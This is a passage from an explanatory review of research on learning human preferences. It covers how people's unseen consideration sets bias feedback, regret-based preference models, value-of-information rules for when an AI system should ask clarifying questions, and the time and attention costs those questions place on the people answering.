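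Even complete data may reveal little, because the test only works when removing one option makes another less popular. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people, covering every possible menu at three levels of difficulty. They found evidence of this pattern only at the middle level. Using stronger assumptions, they estimated that failing to consider every option led 24% of people to choose a worse one when the options were hardest to understand, and 4% when they were easiest.

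The test never reveals anything for the pairs used to train chatbots. Removing one answer leaves only the other, which the rater must then choose every time, so its share can't fall. For pairs, Cattaneo and colleagues therefore also assume that people consider both options at least half as often as they consider only A, and at least half as often as only B. People can then consider A alone at most two-thirds of the time, so if they choose A more often than that, they must sometimes have compared it with B and preferred it. Raters who see two answers side by side probably meet this condition, and a reading record could help check it.

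Other models draw stronger conclusions by making more assumptions or using different data. *Retrieving unobserved consideration sets from household panel data*, by van Nierop, Bronnenberg and colleagues, presents a model in which marketing can affect what people consider separately from what they choose. They report that it reliably recovered consideration sets in experimental data. The method in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) needs only menus of one or two options, if the researcher controls which attributes people see and shows those attributes one at a time.

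Cheung and colleagues estimate how often displayed options get people's attention. If a shop always displays a shopper's favourite product but the shopper buys it only 30% of the time, the display can't have got the shopper's attention more than 30% of the time. Researchers could use the same reasoning to put an upper limit on how often the robot's operator considers its proposals, if they occasionally displayed one that they knew the operator would accept after considering it.

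### Modelling what people imagine

People may also compare what they see with something they weren't shown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher reward so far, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

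The paper proposes that people judge behaviour by its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this to language models' reasoning. They argue that someone judging an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. The regret of taking step $o$ after partial solution $q$ is

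$$\text{Regret}(q, o) = V^*(q) - Q^{\mu}(q, o)$$

where $V^*(q)$ is the value of continuing from $q$ as well as possible, and $Q^{\mu}(q, o)$ is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing as the model that wrote it would. (Both values include a penalty for straying too far from a reference model.) People are more likely to prefer the option with less regret.

Suppose two possible next steps have earned no reward yet, but one leads to an expected value of 0.9 and the other to 0.3. If the best continuation is worth 1, their regrets are 0.1 and 0.7. With $\beta = 2$, the person prefers the first step 77% of the time, while a model that counts only the reward so far predicts 50%.

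However, the imagined alternative does not affect this prediction. Both steps start from the same partial solution, so $V^*(q)$ cancels when we compare their regrets, leaving only the expected continuations. The best alternative can affect the comparison when the starting points differ, as they do for the two cars. Even then, the method assumes that people imagine the best possible behaviour. Nearly half of those who failed the division problems in the Game of 24 never tried division, so a rater could easily judge a solution without thinking of the best next step.

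The judgment also depends on what people believe will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) distinguishes the reward already earned from a person's estimate of what will follow. Someone who expects the first car to brake in time may prefer that clip without being any less averse to crashes. Raters who stop reading an answer halfway must also be guessing the rest, and may guess wrong.

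Some evidence suggests that regret describes people's judgments well. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it fitted a set of human preferences better than the reward so far did. But Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test whether people imagine alternatives. The training data were synthetic preferences and pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, so no human rater had to imagine any.

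The regret method performed well. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from a small model, with a correction for length, it won 37% of comparisons with a standard set of answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on preferences, won 24%. But KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't model imagined continuations, won 35%. With a larger model, KTO also beat the main version of the regret method on all five maths tests. The results therefore support using the method to train models, but they don't show that it reveals what a rater had in mind.

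### Compared with a direct question

| Method | Accuracy | Effort for the person | Alternatives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of displayed options | Exact about what was displayed, but not about what the person weighed | Almost none | Only displayed options |
| Reading record | Good at finding skipped text if the mouse or camera follows the eyes | Slower reading or a webcam | Only displayed options |
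| Patterns of choices | Sound if the assumptions hold, but often inconclusive | None beyond many ordinary choices | Options that are sometimes missing from the menu |
| Imagined alternatives | Untested against what people imagined | None | Whatever the system can evaluate |
| Direct question | Better for recent attention than for causes, with some omissions | An answer each time | Anything the person remembers and can describe |

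The clearest advantage of asking people directly is that they can report alternatives that logs miss. For example, the operator may have considered moving the pot instead of the carrot, and no log would show that. Automatic records work better when feedback is frequent, since nobody could answer a question every half second. They also don't require people to remember what they saw.

If an option was on display, the robot can update its belief from a record, such as camera footage, using the same rule it uses for an answer. It replaces the probability that the person would give a particular answer with the probability that they would leave a particular trace. A camera and a question with the same error rates would change the robot's belief by the same amount, so the better source is the one that produces fewer errors for the effort it takes.

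A few questions can also measure how accurate a log is. After a takeover, Jiang and colleagues' robot could replay a random sample of the proposals it had labelled as rejected and ask the operator, "Would this have been all right?" The operator wouldn't need to remember seeing the proposals. If they accepted a third of the sample, about a third of the other rejection labels would probably be wrong too, and the robot could give all of them less weight.

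## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Even an accurate answer can waste a person's time if the system would do the same thing whatever they said. The *value of information* is how much better a system expects to act after an answer than without it. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. The net value of a question $q$ is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q) \, \max_a E[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a E[U(a)] \;-\; c(q)$$

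where $U(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, $y$ is a possible answer and $c(q)$ is the cost of asking. The first term is the best payoff the system can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the best payoff it can expect if it acts now. The difference between these two terms is the value of information. The system should ask the question with the highest net value, or act without asking if no question has a positive one. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of information in the same way to decide when a recommendation system should stop asking.

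### Buying the next pack of peanuts

Suppose the robot has watched the shopper buy the flashy pack and must now buy the next pack itself. Its payoff is 1 if it buys the kind the shopper likes and 0 otherwise. As before, there was a 50% chance that the shopper saw the dull pack, and $\beta = 2$. So the robot is 63% sure that the shopper likes flashy packs, and buying another one has an expected payoff of 0.63.

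The robot could first ask, "Did you see the dull pack?" If answers are accurate, a third of the shoppers who made this purchase will say yes, which raises the robot's belief to 0.88. The other two-thirds will say no, which lowers it to 0.50. The robot has no reason to switch to the dull pack in either case, so its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.88) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.50) = 0.63$$

This is the same as before, so the question is worth nothing.

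The question becomes useful if the robot has a safe default, such as a third pack that every shopper finds acceptable, with a payoff of 0.60. The robot should then buy the flashy pack after a "yes" and the default after a "no", which raises its expected payoff by 0.067, to 0.69. The gain falls to 0.041 if a fifth of the shoppers who saw the dull pack deny it and a tenth of those who missed it claim they saw it.

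If the shopper says no, the robot can also show them both packs and ask, "Which would you take?" When $\beta = 2$, people choose the pack they like 88% of the time, so following their choice has an expected payoff of 0.88. But the robot could ask everyone to choose between the two packs and skip the question about the dull pack.

| What the robot does before buying | Expected payoff | With a safe default worth 0.60 | Questions per shopper |
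|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Asks "Did you see the dull pack?" | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Asks that, then asks for a comparison if the answer is no | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.67 |
| Asks everyone for a comparison | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |

The comparison alone does as well as the two-step approach and needs fewer questions. Asking about the dull pack first lets the third of shoppers who say yes skip the comparison, so the two-step approach saves effort only if that first question takes less than a third as much effort to answer as the comparison.

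The value also depends on how often the robot will use the answer. With the safe default, a gain of 0.067 per pack adds up to 3.3 over fifty packs, while the shopper answers only once. This total is an upper limit, because the robot could also learn from the shopper's reactions to the first few packs.

### Informative answers that change nothing

Without the safe default, "Did you see the dull pack?" is worth nothing, even though the answer always changes the robot's belief. A robot that chose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, would still ask it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them but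 wouldn't help the assistant choose.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove that the value of information is never negative for a system that always takes the best action available, as long as the answer doesn't change which actions are available. Intuitively, this is because the system could always ignore the answer. They also show that the value is zero if the system would act the same way after every answer. An answer may also give the system permission to act, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes in its version of the calculation. For example, a robot that is already sure which pack to buy may still need the shopper's approval to spend the money.

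Real systems don't always take the best action, so an answer can make them do worse. Huang and colleagues therefore measure what a question is worth to a particular language model. They run the same task several times from the same point, sometimes with a scripted question and sometimes letting the model continue by itself, and compare the results. The model may ask its own questions in the latter runs, so the comparison measures only what the scripted question adds beyond those.

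Several experiments suggest that information gain is a poor substitute for the value of information. When Huang and colleagues used an estimate of information gain to decide which questions a model should practise, the model did worse in all six test settings than when they used the value of information, and in two of them it did worse than with no guidance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain produced similarly accurate answers to ambiguous queries but took more questions, 1.3 to 2.8 times as many with one model.

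An older study of film recommendations, *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012), compared ways to choose which film to ask a user to rate next. Choosing by the value of information improved the recommendations most. Choosing the film whose ratings varied most across all users was hardly better than choosing at random. People may disagree strongly about a film that the system would never recommend to this user.

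### When a question about alternatives can win

Plain comparisons have another advantage. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that, under several common models of how people respond, the best set of items to ask about is also the best set to recommend. The robot can offer the shopper its two best guesses, and their choice both answers the question and settles what to buy. After a question about last week's purchase, the robot still has to decide what to buy, so the question is worth asking only if it provides something that a comparison can't provide as easily.

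One such case is a choice from many options. Suppose the shopper bought one of twenty packs, one of which is their favourite. They were equally likely to have looked at all twenty or to have noticed only the one they bought. With $\beta = 5$, the purchase is their favourite with probability $e^5/(e^5 + 19) = 0.89$ if they looked at everything, but only 0.05 if they noticed one pack. The robot therefore believes with probability 0.47 that they bought their favourite, so it should buy the safe default, which is worth 0.60.

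Asking "Did you look at the others?" raises the expected payoff to 0.74. Asking the shopper to compare their pack with one of the other nineteen raises it only to 0.63. Asking them to choose again from all twenty would raise it to 0.89, but they would have to inspect the whole shelf.

An open question can also reveal options missing from the robot's list, which a comparison of listed packs can't do. The formula can't measure this benefit unless the robot assigns some probability to options outside its list.

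A single answer can also change how the robot should interpret a lot of past feedback. Suppose the robot has a receipt for twenty products, each of which comes in two brands. The shopper may have gone to a supermarket that stocks both brands of everything, or to a corner shop that stocks only one brand of each product, chosen without regard to this shopper's tastes. If the two shops are equally likely and $\beta = 2$, the robot is 69% sure, for each product, that the shopper prefers the brand they bought.

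Suppose again that every product has a safe default worth 0.60. Asking which shop it was raises the expected payoff from 0.69 to 0.74 per product, or by 1.0 across the receipt. Asking for a comparison of two coffee brands raises it by 0.19 for coffee and by nothing for the other nineteen products. Twenty comparisons would add 3.8, so comparisons are still better if each question subtracts almost nothing from the payoff. But if each question subtracts 0.25, no single comparison is worth asking for, while the question about the shop is still worth asking.

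Valuing questions one at a time can miss useful combinations. Boutilier and colleagues warn that two questions may be worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose the robot is again choosing between the two packs of peanuts, but the safe default is worth 0.95. Asking whether the shopper saw the dull pack can make the robot at most 88% sure of what they like, and asking for a comparison can make it at most 93% sure, so neither question alone would justify giving up the default. If the shopper says they saw the dull pack and then picks the flashy one, the robot becomes 98% sure and should buy the flashy pack. The gain here is less than 0.01, but a system that looks only one question ahead would miss larger gains in the same way.

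### Choosing clarifying questions

Most research on when a system should ask questions concerns requests with missing details. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked questions that readers might ask about posts on technical help forums. They give the example of someone who needs help configuring a computer that runs Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. The make of the person's wifi card is unlikely to matter, and a question about one exact version of the software will probably get an unhelpful "no". Their model scores a question $q$ about a post $p$ by

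$$\sum_a P(a \mid p, q) \, U(p + a)$$

where $U(p + a)$ measures how complete the post would be with answer $a$ added.

Rao and Daumé trained the model on data from about 77,000 posts and had experts, two per post, judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. For 27.7% of the posts, the model's top question was one that at least one expert had chosen as the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random choice. The advantage over the similar network is small, and the differences between the neural networks were no longer significant when the originally asked question was removed from the candidates. The score also leaves out the value of acting now and the burden of asking, so it can rank questions but can't show whether any of them is worth asking.

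Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, include both. Their system uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible user intention is, predict how the user would answer each candidate question, and work out what it would believe after each answer. It asks the question with the highest net value and acts when no question has a positive one. They tested it in four domains:

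- guessing an animal from a list of 100, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess
- diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, with a payoff of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of their earlier choices
- shopping online from a request with details removed.

Dong and colleagues compared the system with acting immediately, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident enough, and telling the model to ask when necessary. They report that it matched or beat the best of these methods in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the other methods for each per-question penalty and hadn't tuned their own. The largest gain, 1.36 points, came from the animal and medical tasks combined, where they also tried five values for this penalty.

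| Cost per question | Best competing method | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the two highest penalties for asking, the method did worse than the best competing method. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method kept asking and scored below zero. With accurate probabilities, asking only when the net value is positive shouldn't do worse on average than acting immediately, so the language model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for medical conditions than for animals. Questions about alternatives often have little value, so even a modest overestimate could make a robot ask one when it shouldn't.

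Asking too few questions can also be a problem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) turning ordinary-language requests into database queries. The agents tended to stop asking questions too early, and forcing them to ask more improved their results. But when told to ask ten questions, they asked an average of 4.8 about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

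If people can easily correct a system's mistakes, it may not need to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous queries. When users could correct a wrong answer, their system reduced the combined number of questions and corrections, while the competing methods increased it. Suppose the shopper can always tell when the robot has bought the wrong pack, and the robot then replaces it with the right one. Buying the flashy pack without asking has an expected payoff of $1 - 0.37k$, where $k$ is the payoff lost when a pack has to be replaced. Asking for a comparison first raises this to $1 - 0.12k$, before subtracting the payoff lost by asking. The comparison is therefore worth asking for only if asking loses less than about a quarter as much payoff as a replacement.

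Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their system on household cooking tasks. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it needed only around a fifth as many questions. As in the other experiments on language-model agents described here, researchers simulated the users' replies. Real people may misunderstand a question or not know the answer, which would make asking less valuable.

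### When in a task to ask

An answer may come too late to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplying it partway through the task. They ran more than 6,000 trials on 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with up to four models.

The missing information was either a *goal* (what the agent has to produce, such as a file in a particular format), an *input* (the data it needs, or where to find it), a *constraint* (a rule, such as a date range) or *context* (background knowledge). The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that use software tools. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on how much of the task had passed when the agent received the information.

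| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Context | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Clarifying the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the task as at the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after only one or two. An agent that has already built its output in the wrong format has to start again. Missing inputs are easier to recover from, because the agent can search for the right data and sometimes finds it without help. Supplying constraints made no difference even at the start, so these results show little about when to ask about them. The context results come from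 only five combinations of task and model.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a benchmark of code repairs, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 46% of the time, while those that learned it 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time. Late information about inputs and constraints also helped. These results contradict the paper's summary, which describes any clarification after the midpoint as worse than none. On a third benchmark, of office tasks, agents failed so often that the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The evidence that goal information loses value steeply with delay therefore comes mostly from one set of short tasks.

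Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask during the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three had been warned that critical information might be missing.

Newer models still ask little about some of the most important gaps in their instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5% of the tasks but succeeded at none, because they broke that constraint or another one every time. The researchers estimated that giving agents the full instructions whenever they asked for clarification would have raised success by only 3.2 percentage points for missing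 constraints, compared with 24.1 points for missing goals. Agents can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing, so they have a less obvious reason to ask than when they don't know the goal.

The best time to ask also depends on what else the system could be doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that an agent with more independent work can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't find the best order by each ranking its own questions separately.

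### From missing goals to past choices

The questions in these studies were about the current task, not about what someone considered during an earlier choice. The formula covers both, but the gains and best times to ask probably don't apply to questions about earlier choices. An agent that learns the user wants a different file format will almost certainly change what it does. But learning that a shopper never saw the dull pack only weakens one piece of evidence about their taste, so the robot may still buy the same peanuts.

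Delay also has a different effect. An agent loses work when it discovers the goal late, but a robot that keeps a record of past purchases can reinterpret them whenever it learns what the shopper saw. It still needs to ask early, because shoppers forget what they saw and because it may make bad purchases in the meantime.

The results on missing constraints are a closer parallel. A robot with the wrong assumed set may see nothing unusual about a purchase, so it can't rely on confusion to prompt a question. Calculating the value of information doesn't solve this, because the calculation uses the robot's own beliefs. With a safe default worth 0.60, asking about the dull pack is worth 0.067 to a robot that started out 50% sure the shopper saw it. This falls to 0.018 if the robot started out 90% sure, and to zero if it was certain, even if wrong. A robot should therefore also ask about a small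 random sample of purchases where it sees no need to ask, and use the answers to correct how sure it is about what people saw.

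## What the questions cost the people who answer them

The value-of-information formula subtracts a single number for the cost of asking, but a question burdens people in several ways. They spend time reading it and replying, and may have to work to remember what they were considering. They also have to stop what they were doing and pick it up again afterwards. If the questions keep coming, they may tire and answer carelessly, which makes the answers less useful.

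Time is the easiest burden to add up. Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and follows each one with a question about alternatives that takes 20 seconds to answer. People would spend about 556 hours answering these questions, or about 28 hours if the company asked about only a random 5% of the comparisons.

The burden depends on how long the comparisons themselves take. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts typically took 21 to 28 seconds to compare two paintings, so a 20-second question after each pair would have added 71% to 95% to their work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long chatbot answers, so the same question would have added only 5%.

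The company could instead spend the 556 hours on more comparisons. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, measured a time of 57 seconds per comparison for trained annotators. At that rate, the company would get about 35,000 more comparisons, increasing its data by about a third. To be the better use of the time, the questions have to teach the system more than those extra comparisons would.

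### How long different questions take

Researchers have timed few questions about alternatives, so the best evidence comes from similar tasks.

| Question | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| "What else did you consider?" | 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to talk through a judgment while watching a replay of it |
| "Did you see this one?" | No known measurement |
| "Which one instead?" | 28 seconds when asked by itself |
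| "Why not that one?" | 36 seconds on top of a 419-second comparison, with reasons ticked from a list |

In a study by He and colleagues, 32 annotators compared chatbot answers and then explained their thinking while watching a replay of their session. Explaining took about five times as long as comparing. Naming the other options they considered should be much quicker than narrating a whole decision, so five times is probably an upper limit.

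The explanations made annotators' judgments somewhat easier to predict. He and colleagues gave language models a few examples of one annotator's judgments and had them predict whether that annotator would choose the first answer, the second or neither in other cases. Adding the explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for judgments of harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Adding logs of how annotators used the screen, which took them no extra time, lowered it to 45.7% and 49.2%. Accuracy was highest for both tasks with eight explained examples, which would take an annotator about 46 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the judgments alone.

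Asking for reasons during the judgment seems to take far less time. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, tick reasons for each mark, and then pick the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds (9%) longer than picking an answer without marking anything. People marked about ten passages per pair, with nearly four reasons each, which they could hardly have done in 36 seconds, so the marking must have replaced some of the thinking they would otherwise have done before choosing. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) likewise found that experienced crowd workers could give reasons in almost no extra time.

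The same saving appears in *Active Learning for Coreference Resolution using Discrete Annotation* (2020). Annotators judged whether two phrases in a text referred to the same thing and, if not, picked the correct match. Picking took 28 seconds when it was the only question, but answering the yes-or-no question first made it significantly easier. The 28-second figure comes from a single half-hour session.

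All these people still had the material in front of them. A shopper who has left the shop would first have to remember what was on the shelf, so answering "Why not the flashy one?" would probably take longer.

No known study compares the mental effort of answering recall, recognition and "why not?" questions about the same choice. The students' ratings in Basu and colleagues' study and the workload scores in Merker and colleagues' robot study don't separate the three types of question. The survey design in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) could be used to compare them. After each writing task, participants rated how demanding the task was and, separately, how demanding they found the questions about the AI's plan.

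### Interruption and tiredness

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured what people gain and lose when a robot saves its questions for later. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses tidied household objects and taught a robot about them, such as who owned a cup and what it was used for. In one condition they decided what to tell the robot. In the others the robot asked questions, either during the tidying or afterwards.

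| Rating from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Person decides what to teach | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to reconstruct what they had been doing | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |

Asking questions only at the end made people reconstruct more of what they had done, and one participant went back to the table to look at an object before answering. There is weaker evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, because the difference across the three conditions was not statistically significant. Overall workload barely changed. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to choose the timing themselves.

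The participants were young people who answered questions about familiar kinds of objects in a short laboratory session. Someone who rates chatbot answers all day faces a different problem. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. No known study has measured how quickly answers about alternatives get worse over a long session.

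The peanut example shows how much tiredness could matter. When the robot had a safe default worth 0.60, an accurate answer to "Did you see the dull pack?" was worth 0.067. If a tired shopper answers half of these questions at random, the value falls to 0.027, but each question takes just as long to answer.

### Putting a budget on questions

Counting questions misses some of the burden, because one question may be much harder or more pointless than another. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore charge an agent for each question $q$ and add up the charges over a session:

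$$\sum_q \left[ 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r(q)}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}\right) \right]$$

A language model scores each question from 0 to 20 on how easy it is to read and answer, $r(q)$, and from 0 to 10 on how worthwhile it is, $v(q)$. A question scores highly on $v$ only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. A clear and necessary question counts as 1 unit of burden on the user, and a clear but pointless one counts as 2, though these units don't correspond to minutes.

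Two annotators checked the formula by reading pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, their judgments of which conversation was more tiring matched the formula's ranking 75% of the time. The score for worthwhile questions did nearly as well by itself, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions was little better than chance, at 57%. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones, though the annotators were reading the conversations rather than taking part in them.

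Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight language models could ask in customer-service and shopping tasks, where GPT-5.5 played the user.

| Limit per session | Questions asked | Reduction in cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 86% | 49% |

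The last column is the fairer measure of the reward lost to the limits, because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. Agents were also more likely to combine questions when they could send fewer messages. The share of messages containing more than one question rose from 53% with no limit to 64% with a limit of one message. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the people answering by only 16%.

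The researchers also tried to improve the agents' choice of questions without training the models. Before an agent sends a question, a second call to the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said, then approves, rewrites or blocks it. Under the same limits, this check reduced the burden on users by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions but only 5% of the most worthwhile ones. Without the record, the check did not distinguish between them.

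In the shopping tasks, the check mistook options on a product page for the shopper's preferences, which matters for questions about alternatives. It would block a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, although the list doesn't show which size the shopper wants. When Zhang and colleagues required a specific reason for blocking each question, three GPT models blocked 10% of their draft questions instead of 29%, and their average reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2 out of 100.

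### Sharing one person's attention

A question to a busy person also delays every other question waiting for them. Wang and colleagues work out when an agent should look for the answer itself first. Suppose the agent has no other work to do, and one search will find the answer if it is in the records. The agent should search before asking if the probability $p$ that the records contain the answer satisfies

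$$p > \frac{w + ac}{\kappa + w + a\eta}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search, $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $\kappa$ is the cost of interrupting the person, $\eta$ is the cost of their time in answering, and $a$ is the probability that they are available in any period. With $w = \kappa = \eta = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the agent should search first if $p$ is above 0.42. If an interruption costs only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.66.

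An agent that has already asked can keep searching until the person is free, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. With the original numbers, another search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of success, because finding the answer saves the person's time and an average wait of two periods.

When one person answers questions for several tasks, an agent that finds its own answer by searching lets the person get to the other questions sooner. In one test, language-model agents handled four purchases at a time for a scripted person who was available a quarter of the time. A search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success at the first attempt, so it wasn't worthwhile for any agent that considered only its own task. Under a policy that counted the delays to the other tasks, the agents searched 3.6 times on average and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0. This reduced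 total costs by 11% on average, but the test covered only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. The scripted person always answered correctly, and the agents couldn't guess and redo the work later.

For questions about alternatives, searching is more useful for identifying the choice set than the consideration set. The robot may be able to look up whether the shop stocked the dull pack, but the records won't show whether the shopper considered it.

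Agents can also adjust to information about the person. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from agents' instructions and let the agents ask a simulated user for it. In one experiment, they added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and measured how many checkpoints (intermediate goals) it reached across 300 attempts.

| Note about the user | Checkpoints reached | Questions | Percentage points gained per question |
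|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor, waiting to answer | 64.9% | 266 | 0.09 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 63.1% | 241 | 0.10 |
| No note | 62.6% | 186 | 0.13 |
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed | 56.0% | 124 | 0.13 |

Without any questions, the agent reached 39.3%. It gained more per question from the busy executive than from the supervisor, but that doesn't make the executive's note the better instruction, because it led the agent to skip questions nearly as useful as the ones it still asked. With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the executive's note and gained 6.6 percentage points, or about 0.11 points per question. The supervisor's note added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or 0.03 per question, so most of those extra questions were of little use.

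### Ways to ask less

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to ask about a random sample. A 5% sample of the 100,000 comparisons gives 5,000 answers, enough to estimate within about 1.4 percentage points how often raters overlook an option. Even 500 answers, which take less than three hours, would give an estimate within about 4.4 points. But a sample doesn't show what happened in the other comparisons.

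Asking only about surprising feedback targets cases where the system's assumptions visibly fail, but it misses mistakes that lead to feedback the system expects. Suppose a robot wrongly assumes that the shopper saw both packs the first time, and so becomes 88% sure that they like flashy ones. It then expects another flashy purchase with 79% probability. If the shopper overlooks the dull pack again and buys the flashy one, the purchase reinforces the robot's mistaken belief and the robot never asks. If the system also asks about a random sample of feedback, it should use only that sample to estimate how common such mistakes are.

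Batching questions replaces many interruptions with one, but people then have to remember more, as Hu and colleagues' participants did. A robot could limit this by batching only questions that don't depend on memory, such as "Which of these would you take?", and asking the others straight away.

One-tap answers save typing and work well for a single doubtful option. But they can't reveal an alternative that isn't on the buttons, and a tired person can press "yes" as easily as "no". A "something else" button that opens a text box can capture some of the missing alternatives, but only from people willing to type.

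A system can also use time that people already spend waiting. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, a tool for the short waits while an AI agent works. When 16 people rated whether they had considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of themselves, the median rose from 4 to 6 out of 7 with the tool. Sidecar helps people choose what to do next, but it doesn't help the system interpret an earlier choice.

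### When not asking costs more

Asking people fewer questions can leave them with more work later. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks that it could complete with full instructions. When they removed essential information, it completed 47 tasks without asking questions and 78 when it could ask a simulated user. A task counted as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Without a short question, a user would often have had to discover the failure, explain what was missing and wait for the agent to start again.

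The same trade-off applies to the peanuts. Suppose the robot has no safe default, and returning the wrong pack takes the shopper ten minutes. Asking the shopper to compare the two packs before buying lowers the chance of a mistake from 37% to 12%. That saves two and a half minutes on average, far more than the 20 seconds the comparison takes. Asking "Did you see the dull pack?" still wouldn't change what the robot buys, so it isn't worth the shopper's time.

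Rework is visible, but a wrongly learned preference may never produce a complaint, because a shopper who doesn't know about the dull pack won't object when the robot keeps buying the flashy one. So a system that counts only corrections will underestimate the harm of not asking. It could check for such errors by occasionally offering an option it has classed as rejected.

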